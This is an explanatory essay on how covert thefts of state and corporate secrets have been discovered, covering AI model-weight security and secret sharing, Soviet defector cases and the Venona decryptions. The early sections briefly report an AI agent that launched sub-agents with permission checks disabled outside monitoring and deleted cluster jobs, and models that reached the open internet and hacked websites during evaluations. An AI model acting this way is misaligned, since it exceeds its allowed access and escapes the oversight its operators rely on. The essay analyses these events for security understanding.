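# How covert thefts of classified and proprietary secrets have come to light

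## Stolen copies, secret shares and what it means for a theft to come to light

In a covert theft, someone copies information that a government has classified or a company keeps secret, without the owner noticing. The information may be a weapon design, a cipher, an industrial process, source code or, more recently, the file of numbers that makes up an AI model. Here, the "owner" is the state or company whose secret someone copied, and the "receiving organisation" is the intelligence service, state or company that ends up with the copy.

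Copying differs from ordinary stealing because the owner still has the original, so nothing goes missing. When Soviet sources inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, passed its designs to Moscow, the originals stayed in their files and the work went on as before. The owner of a copied secret loses exclusive possession of it, but cannot see that loss directly because the copies are in other people's files.

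A small accident at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, illustrates how much owners rely on damage to alert them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps by itself) an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched further agents with their permission checks switched off, outside the company's automated monitoring. Staff found out because one of these agents deleted many jobs running on the cluster. If the agents had only read and copied files, nothing would have gone missing, probably nobody would have investigated, and anyone who did would have found no monitoring record.

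Copying usually leaves some trace, such as an entry in an access log or a burst of outgoing data. But the trace helps only if somebody keeps it and has a reason to read it, and a thief with legitimate access leaves much the same traces on the day of the theft as on any other day. Much of the evidence in known cases therefore came from people who knew about the theft, from the receiving organisation's messages and papers, or from something that organisation built.

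### Splitting a model's weights into shares

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. One way to prevent any single party from holding a usable copy is secret sharing, which splits data into pieces called shares, so that too few shares reveal nothing but enough of them together restore the whole.

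For example, suppose the secret is the digit 7. The person splitting it draws a random digit from 0 to 9, say 4, and gives it to the first holder. The second holder gets 3, the digit that must be added to 4 to make 7. The addition is modulo 10, so only the last digit of the sum counts. If the first share were 9, the second would be 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7.

The first holder has a 4. If the other share is 0, the secret is 4; if it is 1, the secret is 5; if it is 9, the secret is 3. Every digit is still possible, and each one corresponds to exactly one value of the share he lacks. His 4 was drawn at random, independently of the secret, so it makes no digit more likely than it was before. The second holder's 3 doesn't change the probabilities either, because for any secret s, she would hold a 3 only if the random draw was s − 3 (modulo 10), and that has a probability of one in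 ten whatever s is. More computing power would not help either of them, because the missing information is in the other share.

To split a model, its owner writes each weight as a whole number and repeats the procedure with a modulus much larger than 10. The owner draws a new random number for each weight, because reusing one would leak the differences between weights. Each share is a file of random-looking numbers at least as long as the original. With five holders, the owner draws four random numbers per weight and computes a fifth so that all five add up to the weight under that modulus. Any four holders who pool their shares still learn nothing about the weights.

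Other versions need only some of the shares. Suppose the line is y = 7 + 5x, modulo 11, where 7 is the secret and 5 is a random number. Three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 6 and 0. A single point lies on one line for each possible secret, so it reveals nothing about the secret, but two points determine the line. The first two holders subtract 1 from 6 to get the slope, 5, then subtract the slope from the value at x = 1 to get the value at x = 0, which is 1 − 5 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. Losing one share no longer destroys the secret, but two dishonest holders can now recover it, whereas the simpler scheme would have required all three.

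The holders can run the model without reassembling it, because they can calculate on the shares directly. Say a second secret, 5, has the shares 9 and 6. The first holder adds his two shares (4 + 9, giving 3) and the second adds hers (3 + 6, giving 9). Their results add up to 2, the last digit of 7 + 5, and neither has seen the 7 or the 5. Multiplication is also possible but takes more work, because the holders must exchange messages masked with further random numbers. Additions and multiplications make up most of what a model does. The protocol is the agreed set of rules about who computes and sends what, and when.

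### Why passive pooling leaves no trace in the protocol

All of this depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that the share holders will not secretly combine their shares to rebuild the weights (share pooling). In the one-digit case, the first holder only has to tell the second "four".

Some kinds of cheating can be detected from inside a protocol. If a holder sends a 5 where the rules call for a 4, the result comes out wrong, and designers can add checks that expose the false value. Such checks cannot detect passive pooling, in which holders pool their shares but still run the agreed protocol correctly. Each holder copies a file it is entitled to hold, on a machine it controls, much as it would for a backup, and then passes the copy on by some other route. The messages it sends under the protocol depend on its share, the data the model is processing and the random numbers it draws,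 and copying the share changes none of these. Any given record of the messages is therefore equally likely whether or not the holders have pooled, so even an auditor with a perfect record of every message could not use a statistical test to tell the two cases apart.

Cryptographers prove that such a scheme is secure by assuming that fewer than a certain number of holders collude. The proof cannot be evidence that this assumption holds, so a cleverer protocol would not close this gap.

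Pooling does, however, cause events outside the protocol. Somebody has to move one or more very large files between holders, store the rebuilt weights and run them on a lot of hardware, and a number of people have to know. Secret operations have long faced these problems, so the history of espionage and trade-secret theft is relevant to a question about cryptography. Passive pooling differs from most thefts in one way that favours the thief. Most thefts include a step the thief had no right to take, such as breaking in or carrying a document out of the building. In passive pooling, every holder has its share by agreement, and the wrongdoing begins only when the holders combine their shares.

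### Four dates, and the routes by which evidence arrives

"The theft came to light after ten years" can mean that ten years passed before the owner learned of the theft, before someone established who carried it out (attribution), or before the public was told (public disclosure). The detection lag is the time from the first theft, since thieves with good access tend to come back, until the owner learns of it. It can't be worked out from an account that gives only the year of a trial or a newspaper story.

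The dates need not fall in that order. An owner may learn of a theft from the press, at the same time as the public. A defector may name a spy before anybody knows what the spy took. Governments sometimes know the thief's name for years and keep quiet, because an arrest would reveal how they found out.

An April 2026 incident at Anthropic shows how much depends on which interval is measured, although it involved unauthorised use of models rather than theft of weights. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's account, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The 90 minutes is Anthropic's response time, while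 the detection lag was about two weeks if the access lasted until containment. Anthropic's detailed public account followed in August, about four months later, and the summary does not include the date when the contractors were identified.

A channel, in what follows, is a route by which evidence of a theft reaches the owner or the public. The historical cases fall into six:

- defectors, who leave the receiving organisation and tell the other side what they know, and penetration agents, who secretly report to the other side while still working there;
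- intercepted messages that codebreakers manage to read later;
- seized documents and opened archives;
- whistleblowers and leaks from the thief's side;
- tips, logs and searches on the owner's side;
- the thief's own use of the secret, when a product, document or program contains a fingerprint, a detail very unlikely to arise without copying.

Only the fifth of these routes depends mainly on what the owner does at home. Some thefts never come to light by any route, and the undetected fraction is their share of all thefts. It complicates any history of the subject, because historians can measure the time to discovery only for thefts that have been discovered.

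### Where the AI companies stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale of security for model weights. Daily Sabah, which carried Reuters' version of the story, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the rating, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

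The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that the American research institute RAND published in May 2024. The study lists 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights and sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs on a small budget to the best-resourced states. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. Each security level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker. The lowest level consists of off-the-shelf precautions. The highest requires advanced isolation from outside networks and includes measures that were not yet feasible when the study was published.

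According to Gupta, Level 3 is enough to deter cybercriminals and other attackers without state support, but may not be enough against a sophisticated operation backed by a country such as China. A higher level would require cutting systems off from external networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments would have to keep working together on the problem.

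The anonymous rating, which Reuters could not confirm, would be weak evidence alone, but it matches what Anthropic had already conceded in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic uses its own scale, and its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) is different from RAND's level 3. It had earlier described the ASL-3 protections as more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. According to ai.rud.is, the August report explicitly puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that attack through novel chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the passage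 the same way and considers the position unacceptable, given how capable the company's unreleased models have become.

For share pooling, the gap on insiders probably matters more than the gap on states. A share holder has an insider's access by design, on machines that its own staff administer. Bringing every holder up to RAND's highest security level would protect each share against outsiders, but would do very little to stop the managements of two holders from agreeing to pool their shares.

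The closest thing to a report that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights is second-hand. In April 2025 TIME covered a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They say they learned, in conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators, of one case in which attackers struck a top American technology company's AI data centre and stole intellectual property. TIME's account does not name the company, the thief or the informants, and it gives only one of the four dates, the disclosure, and that only in part. The claim may well be true, but it does not establish a theft of weights, because the account does not specify whether the intellectual property was model weights, source code or something else.

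The companies do openly report a form of copying called distillation, in which the copier sends a model a great many requests and trains a second model on the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic described one such effort as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*. The copier ends up with an imitation and never holds the original model's weights. The requests also pass through the developer's own servers, which gives the developer a chance to notice them that it would not have if a stolen file were running on someone else's machines.

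These reports do not settle the question, and they are weak grounds for assuming the answer is no. Security that does not stop a capable state may also fail to detect it, and Anthropic has a mixed record of noticing problems in its own systems. As thezvi points out, the company's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic learned of this only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

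## Defectors and recruited sources inside the thief's organisation

An owner who has not noticed a theft may still learn of it from someone in the organisation that received the secrets. Before an intelligence service can make much use of stolen papers, a clerk registers them, translators and engineers work out what they contain, and copies go to the ministry or design bureau that asked for them. Most of these people never learn the spy's name, but they know that somebody is supplying the material, and any of them may change sides.

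A defector can talk freely, but he learns nothing new after he leaves, and his old colleagues can warn the spies he may expose. A penetration agent can keep copying files and answering questions, as long as the owner of the stolen secrets does not give him away by acting too openly on his reports.

### From a cover name to a person

Intelligence services tell as few people as possible who their spies are, and some spies hide their identity even from the service. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001. He called himself "Ramon Garcia" and refused to tell his handlers who he was, according to the US Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). A source inside the receiving organisation therefore tends to bring fragments, such as a cover name, a document he once saw or the city where a meeting took place.

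Partial information from a defector is sometimes enough to identify a thief. In August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a colonel in the KGB (the main Soviet intelligence service) who had just defected to the United States, told the CIA that he had seen cables about a former CIA employee called "Robert". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) recounts that his debriefers soon worked out that this was Edward Lee Howard. The agency had prepared Howard for a posting to Moscow and then dismissed him in 1983.

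Most leads fit far more people than that. Investigators then list everyone who had access to each betrayed document or operation, and look for names that recur. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees and each of three lost documents reached 500 of them. If access to one document were unrelated to access to the others, about 25 people would have seen any given pair, and only one or two would have seen all three. Real lists shrink much more slowly, because papers on the same subject go to the same people. In March 1993 a joint CIA and FBI team looking for the cause of a series of losses still had 40 CIA employees on its list. In a related search a few years earlier, a CIA investigator had reviewed 90 employees of one office and found ten suspects. He couldn't choose among them because, he said, there were "so many problem personalities...that no one stands out".

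Looking for one name on every list also assumes there is only one spy. In 1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited Soviet sources it had lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six. The second spy was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with very wide access. If Ames had known only about those six, a search for one person who could explain all 16 losses would have cleared both men.

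Dates, travel and money help narrow the list of suspects further. In 1992 Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer on the team, compared the dates of Ames's lunches with a Soviet diplomat to his bank records and found that cash deposits tended to follow the lunches. Ames had reported many of the lunches to the CIA as part of a supposed attempt to recruit the diplomat.

A strong suspicion may still be no use in court. A defector can describe cables he read in Moscow but cannot produce them, and a penetration agent who testifies reveals that he is a spy. FBI agents confronted Howard with Yurchenko's allegations in September 1985. Two days later he slipped their surveillance and left the country, eventually settling in the Soviet Union. In later cases investigators waited longer, hoping to catch the suspect in the act. In 1993 they watched Ames and his wife closely, saw a chalk signal to his handlers on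 a Washington mailbox, and recovered messages to the KGB from his home computer. They arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after his first sale.

### The Farewell case

The fullest example is the exposure of an entire Soviet programme of theft. In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up a KGB branch, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. Its operating arm, Line X, had officers in Soviet embassies and delegations abroad. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) describes the effort as "suspected by a few US Government officials but not documented until 1981".

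Gus Weiss, an economist on the White House's National Security Council staff, was one of those officials. His evidence in the 1970s was a collection of anecdotes. About a third of a 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another Soviet group obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. When Weiss and his colleagues asked for help, intelligence officials said there was "no evidence" of a grand design and that they had "no sources". But the agencies had no instructions to collect intelligence on the subject, so their lack of sources was weak evidence that no such design existed.

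The eventual source was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer and engineer. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces his change of sides to a posting in Paris between 1965 and 1970. Vetrov crashed a car while drunk, and Jacques Prévost, a French acquaintance in the electronics industry, helped him hide the accident from his embassy. Prévost had ties to the DST, the French domestic counter-espionage service. Back in Moscow, Vetrov evaluated the material that Line X sent in, which gave him a view of the programme across many countries. In 1980, disillusioned with Soviet life and possibly resentful about his career, he contacted Prévost and offered to spy.

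Vetrov wanted to deal with the DST, though it had little experience of running agents abroad, because he believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. From the spring of 1981 he passed papers to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market. He never asked for money. The French named the case Farewell, and in July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about it at a summit in Ottawa.

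Weiss says Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents, while Oleson counts some 4,000 pages, which could be much less material. The papers included the names of more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations, over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited, and reports on what Soviet industry had requested and received. Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its collection requirements, and Western losses were heavy in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

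Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) adds that the Soviet Union was spending $1.4 billion a year on the effort and that about 60 per cent of the stolen technology came from the United States. According to an estimate in the Soviet papers, some 5,000 military systems a year benefited from Western research. That estimate may be too high, because the directorate had good reason to overstate its successes to its superiors. A French official who read the papers also noted that Soviet spies got much of their information from open sources, so some of the collection was not theft in the sense used here. The wish lists also showed what Soviet industry still lacked. According to Oleson, it was further behind in computing than the CIA had thought possible.

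Vetrov's documents revealed the thefts to the owners and helped to identify who had supplied the stolen reports, because many of the reports bore a note of when and where the KGB had taken them. Oleson names three of the spies whose careers ended as a result. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, had worked for the KGB since 1973 and passed on information about the Ariane rocket. Manfred Rotsch headed the planning department of the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm and delivered specifications of the Tornado fighter. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, had been passing secrets to the Soviets for about 20 years.

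Governments kept the case quiet at first because Vetrov was still supplying intelligence. The CIA opened a centre for intelligence on technology transfer, and the Pentagon set up groups to assess the damage and tighten controls. France later expelled 47 Soviet officials. Oleson writes that other countries expelled another 150 officers and that the KGB hurriedly withdrew 200 more. Weiss puts the total expelled or compromised at about 200 officers and their sources. The new policy met resistance despite the documents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the FBI thought officials were overstating the losses, and the CIA worried that expulsions from the United States would lead to its own people losing access in Moscow.

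Weiss also claims credit for a more aggressive response. He writes that in January 1982 he proposed using the KGB's shopping list to feed it altered products that would pass inspection but fail later, and that the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did this. Faulty chips reached Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss has a stake in this account, though he cites an earlier report of the programme in the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology*.

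The best-known part of this story is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* that the CIA had planted sabotaged control software on a Siberian gas pipeline and caused an enormous explosion in 1982. Oleson repeats the claim in his main text and lists its economic effects, but his notes give good reasons for doubt. Versions of the story date the explosion anywhere from April to late October. The political scientist Thomas Rid found no media reports from 1982 confirming it, a former KGB official has denied it, and the US government has released nothing to support it. Weiss mentions only flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, with no software or explosion. Secrecy rules may have limited what he could print in 1996, but the omission is odd because he says the plan was his. Some kind of deception programme probably existed,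 but the explosion is unproven.

Vetrov's reporting ended after he attacked his mistress in a parked car in Moscow and stabbed a man to death, which had nothing to do with his espionage. Weiss and Oleson date the attack to early 1982, while Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to November of that year. Accounts of his execution also differ. A court imprisoned him for murder, and the KGB took months to realise that he had also revealed its technology programme.

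Some recipients of the intelligence also doubted it. Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, meant to test whether France would share what it got. According to Weiss, Mitterrand dismissed the head of the DST over this suspicion in 1985. Intelligence services send false defectors, so genuine ones have to overcome the suspicion that they are false too.

### Gouzenko, Chin, Pelton and Hanssen

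On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out with about a hundred secret documents under his clothes. A newspaper and the justice ministry turned him away, and the Canadian police took him in only after men from the embassy had broken into his flat. His documents exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets from a laboratory in Montreal earlier that year, so those thefts came to light within months. The documents included Nunn May's cover name, "Alek", and the arrangements for a meeting in London. British officers watched the meeting place, but he never came. He confessed under questioning in February 1946. Historians still argue about another of Gouzenko's leads, a Soviet source in British intelligence with the cover name "Elli".

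Larry Wu-tai Chin, a translator in the CIA's foreign broadcast service, began passing secrets to China in about 1952. Roughly thirty years later, Yu Qiangsheng, a Chinese state security officer who reported to the Americans before defecting in 1985, gave them the lead that exposed him. Yu did not know the spy's name, but he had details of a trip the man had made to Beijing in early 1982, and the FBI matched them to Chin's travel. Chin had retired by then. He admitted passing documents when agents questioned him in November 1985, and a jury convicted him the following February.

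Ronald Pelton once worked for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In January 1980, after leaving the agency, he sold its secrets to the Soviet embassy in Washington, including the existence of an American tap on a Soviet undersea cable. The tap stopped working in 1981, but the Americans did not learn why until August 1985, when Yurchenko told his debriefers about a former agency employee who had visited the embassy. Yurchenko did not know the man's name, but the FBI still had recordings of calls made to the embassy more than five years earlier, and Pelton's former colleagues recognised his voice.

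Yurchenko then changed his mind and went back to the Soviet embassy in early November 1985, so he could not testify against anyone. Later that month Pelton talked to FBI agents and incriminated himself, which gave prosecutors the case they needed.

In 2000 the FBI bought the KGB's file on "Ramon Garcia", Hanssen's alias, from a former KGB officer, reportedly for about $7 million. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the file did not name the spy, but it listed the roughly 6,000 pages he had handed over and contained dated references to his promotions and postings. The officer also supplied a recording of a short telephone call from 1986, on which FBI agents recognised their colleague Hanssen's voice, and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it.

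Even then the FBI spent about three months gathering fresh evidence. It offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. On 12 February 2001 agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a hiding place, and six days later they arrested him after he left a package at another. More than 21 years had passed since his first theft. The FBI had received what was probably its first warning in late 1986, when it learned that Moscow had arrested two of the bureau's best sources, so identifying him took about fourteen of those years.

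### Wrong suspects and dead sources

For much of the 1990s the FBI looked for Hanssen at the wrong agency. It decided early that the spy worked for the CIA and settled on Brian Kelley, a veteran counterintelligence officer there. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considers the initial choice understandable given the evidence at the time. A long investigation produced no conclusive proof, but the squad became more certain, partly because it believed an "objective and scientific process" had singled him out. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described Kelley as a significant KGB spy, although several senior FBI managers doubted it. Prosecutors were still reviewing the report when the purchased file arrived. Agents who played the tape heard Hanssen instead of Kelley, and the FBI later exonerated Kelley.

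The access lists had probably directed the search towards the CIA. After the losses of 1986, an FBI team tried to establish which of the Bureau's own employees had known about its two arrested sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Document controls were so poor that the team could not tell. It therefore investigated no one, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In 1993 the joint team had a list of 40 names from the CIA but no comparable list from the FBI. Matching a lead against access records can only produce suspects from organisations that keep such records. The FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees in this search until late 2000.

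A spy with the right access can also betray the sources who could expose him. On 13 June 1985 Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten top-level CIA and FBI sources. He later admitted that he did this partly to remove the people best placed to tell the CIA about him. That October Hanssen gave the KGB the names of Motorin and Martynov, which Ames had already supplied. The Soviets executed both sources.

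The CIA could tell from losses on that scale that something was badly wrong, and Ames's handlers apologised for putting him in danger. But the arrests also removed many of the people who could have explained the losses. From 1987 the CIA and FBI tried to recruit new Soviet officers who might know the cause, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged the results of seven years' effort "relatively marginal".

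Meanwhile the KGB fed the investigators false explanations. It made arrested sources contact the Americans as if they were free. In June 1988 it had one of its officers tell the CIA that five of the cases had failed because the sources or their handlers were careless. The story took up analysts' time for the next two years.

Ames was one of the three officers the CIA chose to debrief Yurchenko. He met the defector 20 times in August and September 1985, sometimes alone, and told the KGB everything Yurchenko said. Yurchenko apparently knew nothing about Ames, who was a very recent recruit, but if he had, he might have disclosed it to Ames himself.

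In November 1989, a CIA colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means, which was the first information that pointed directly to him. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage, and the Treasury reported three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the file.

In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation into his own spying in the FBI's computer system. He learned the CIA suspect's name within a day and decided to warn Moscow. In a review, the Inspector General advised the FBI to try harder to recruit officers of hostile services who were likely to know about penetrations of American intelligence, and to control more strictly who could see the information these sources provided.

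## Intercepted messages that were decrypted later

The KGB executed Motorin and Martynov for reporting to the Americans, but it could not retrieve telegrams that a foreign government had already copied. Spies' handlers have to report to headquarters and receive instructions, and in the 1940s Soviet officers abroad did much of this by coded telegram. An opponent who keeps copies can spend decades trying to decrypt them, and can succeed if the cipher has a flaw.

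The best-known case is Venona, an American programme that ran from 1943 to 1980. The US Army's codebreaking service, a forerunner of the National Security Agency (NSA), had been collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams since 1939 without studying them. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher until a few weeks before, began sorting them at Arlington Hall, the service's headquarters in Virginia. According to *The VENONA Story*, the NSA's own history of the programme, the original aim was to read diplomatic traffic. The analysts found five cipher systems among the telegrams, but did not recognise until 1946 that one of them belonged to the KGB.

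### Why a reused pad fails

To encrypt a message, a Soviet cipher clerk first replaced its words and phrases with numbers from a codebook. He then added random digits to those numbers from a page of a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver had copies of.

If the codebook gives 4821 for a word and the next four digits on the pad are 5930, the clerk adds them digit by digit without carrying and sends 9751. Anyone who intercepts 9751 without the pad learns nothing about the word, because the pad digits are random and every four-digit code is equally likely to produce 9751.

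Now suppose another clerk encrypts a second message, 3067, with the same four digits of key and sends 8997. The codebreaker subtracts one ciphertext from the other, again digit by digit: 9 − 8 is 1, 7 − 9 is −2, which counts as 8, and so on.

| | First message | Second message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook number | 4821 | 3067 | 1864 |
| Key | 5930 | 5930 | 0000 |
| Ciphertext | 9751 | 8997 | 1864 |

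The key cancels out, so the codebreaker has the difference between the two original messages without knowing any of the pad's digits.

He still has to separate the two messages by guessing. If he thinks the second message contains 3067, a common codebook number, he adds it to 1864 and gets 4821 for the first. If 4821 also turns up often in other messages, the guess is probably right, and subtracting 3067 from 8997 gives him the key. A wrong guess, such as 2245, would give 3009, which he may never have seen before. A match at one position is weak evidence, but a page of key covers many positions, and a correct guess at one helps him guess the ones next to it.

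The codebreakers first have to find two messages that share a page, among thousands that don't. They can do this by subtracting one message from another and counting how often the result is 0000. With unrelated messages, this happens in about one position in 10,000. If one codebook number makes up a twentieth of all the numbers in use, two messages on the same page will both have it in the same position about once in 400, and the difference there is 0000. Such a pair therefore produces at least 25 times as many 0000s as an unrelated pair.

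The Soviet centre that printed the one-time pads apparently reused some pages. Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found this weakness in the trade telegrams in the autumn of 1943, and Cecil Phillips and his colleagues broke into the KGB's system a year later. The text beneath the encryption was still in code, so Meredith Gardner, a linguist, had to reconstruct a codebook that no American had seen. In December 1946 he read part of a two-year-old message listing the leading scientists of the Manhattan Project.

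Pad reuse was uneven, so the share of messages the codebreakers could read varied. They could read 49 per cent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. For Washington in 1945, the figure was 1.5 per cent. Even solved messages could have gaps, which the translators marked "unrecovered" if more work or more traffic might solve them, and "unrecoverable" if the clerk had used that part of the pad only once.

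### From cover names to Fuchs, Maclean and Hall

The telegrams dealt with the business of running spies, including meetings, travel, complaints and family news, and used cover names in place of real ones. They contained little of the stolen material, which was too bulky to cable. Couriers carried it to Moscow on film, and one message mentions 56 rolls from a single source. The FBI made most of the identifications by comparing details in the telegrams with its files and then investigating. Robert Lamphere, an agent at FBI headquarters, received translations from Gardner from October 1948.

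These are the dates for three of the sources:

| | Klaus Fuchs | Donald Maclean | Theodore Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1944–45 | 1944–45 | November 1944 onwards |
| Decrypted | 1947–49 | 1948–51 | by 1950 |
| Identified | summer 1949 | spring 1951 | 1950 |
| Translations made public | July 1995 | in a later release | July 1995 |

Fuchs was a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British team on the Manhattan Project. He appears in the cables as REST and later as CHARLES. The FBI matched one message from 1944 to a scientific report on separating uranium, and found that Fuchs had written it. This did not prove that he was the spy, since a colleague could have passed on the report. But a message of 16 November 1944 described a KGB contact's visit to CHARLES's sister, who said he had moved to a secret camp and hoped to visit her at Christmas. Fuchs had a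 sister in Massachusetts and had moved that summer to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In a cable of April 1945, Moscow called his information on the bomb "of great value".

The FBI told the British about Fuchs in September 1949, soon after the first Soviet bomb test. He had been passing secrets since 1941, so it took about eight years to find him.

Maclean, a British diplomat, had spied for Moscow since the 1930s and served at the embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. By early 1949 the British knew from the decrypts that someone with the cover name HOMER had leaked embassy telegrams in 1944 and 1945. Identifying HOMER took more than two more years, partly because investigators spent a long time on junior staff. A newly readable passage in a message of June 1944 settled the question. It showed that HOMER had a reason to travel to New York, where his pregnant wife was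 staying with her mother, and these details matched Maclean's circumstances.

Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he offered his knowledge to the Soviets in the autumn of 1944. A KGB officer reported the approach to Moscow in November and gave Hall's full name, because he did not yet have a cover name, so the codebreakers needed no detective work to identify him. Later messages call him MLAD, a form of the Russian word for "young".

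Some matches were less reliable. The KGB sometimes gave the same cover name to different people, and it gave cover names to many people who had nothing to do with espionage, including President Roosevelt, who was KAPITAN. A footnote to one translation from October 1944 identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, an Army machinist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos. Someone later corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist. Analysts rarely went back to fix such notes, so an identification printed under an old translation may be out of date. Several hundred people appear in the messages as Soviet contacts or sources in the United States, and many of them are still unidentified. KGB officers also had some reason to exaggerate a contact's commitment when reporting to Moscow.

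### Why the evidence stayed out of court

A prosecutor who relied on a decrypted cable would have had to explain where it came from. The defence could have demanded the worksheets and questioned the codebreakers, in front of reporters, about which Soviet systems they could read. In February 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, reviewed whether the messages could be used in court and found legal problems as well. The Soviet officers who had written and received the messages would not be available to testify, so a judge might well exclude the messages as hearsay. The text also had many gaps, and the FBI had often inferred the link between a cover name and a defendant.

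The FBI and MI5, the British security service, therefore used Venona to decide whom to investigate and looked elsewhere for evidence. This worked with Fuchs, who told a security officer in October 1949 that his father was moving to East Germany. That gave MI5 a reason to question him without revealing Venona. He confessed in January 1950, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 14 years in prison. The court heard nothing about decrypted telegrams.

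In his confession, he also described his American courier, whom the FBI identified as a chemist called Harry Gold. Gold led agents to Greenglass, who testified against his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg. Gardner had been reading about Julius under the names ANTENNA and LIBERAL since 1947, and one message gave the first name of LIBERAL's wife as "Ethel". The jury that convicted the Rosenbergs in 1951 did not hear about the decrypted messages.

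The FBI had a message containing Hall's full name but no evidence that it was willing or able to show a jury. By the time agents questioned him in Chicago in March 1951, he had left weapons work, so they had little prospect of catching him passing secrets. Hall denied everything, as did Saville Sax, the friend who had acted as his courier. Lona Cohen, a second courier, had disappeared the previous year, so agents could not question her. Hall moved to England in 1962 and worked as a biophysicist at Cambridge. The public learned of the message in 1995, and he died in 1999 without being charged.

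The policy kept the programme secret, but it also meant that Hall went free and that, for decades, people who believed the Rosenbergs innocent had to argue from a trial record that left out some of the strongest evidence against Julius. The evidence against Ethel in the messages is much weaker.

### What Moscow learned about Venona

The Soviets already knew about the codebreaking that the prosecutors were keeping secret. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the KGB who went to the FBI in 1945, said that they had picked up limited information about it in 1944. They then got a better source in William Weisband, a native Russian speaker who had reportedly been a Soviet agent since 1934 and was posted to Arlington Hall in the summer of 1944. The KGB resumed contact with him early the next year, and he worked in the Russian section until his arrest in 1950. Gardner later recalled that Weisband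 had watched him extract the list of atomic scientists.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, was in Washington from 1949 to 1951 and regularly received summaries of the translations as part of his job. The CIA got its first official briefing in 1953, years after Weisband had told the KGB.

The warnings did not stop Venona because the Soviets, as the NSA history puts it, "could not, at any rate, get the messages back". In 1948 the Soviet Union changed many of its ciphers to protect later messages, and the Americans lost access to most of the current traffic they had been reading. Weisband was probably a large part of the reason.

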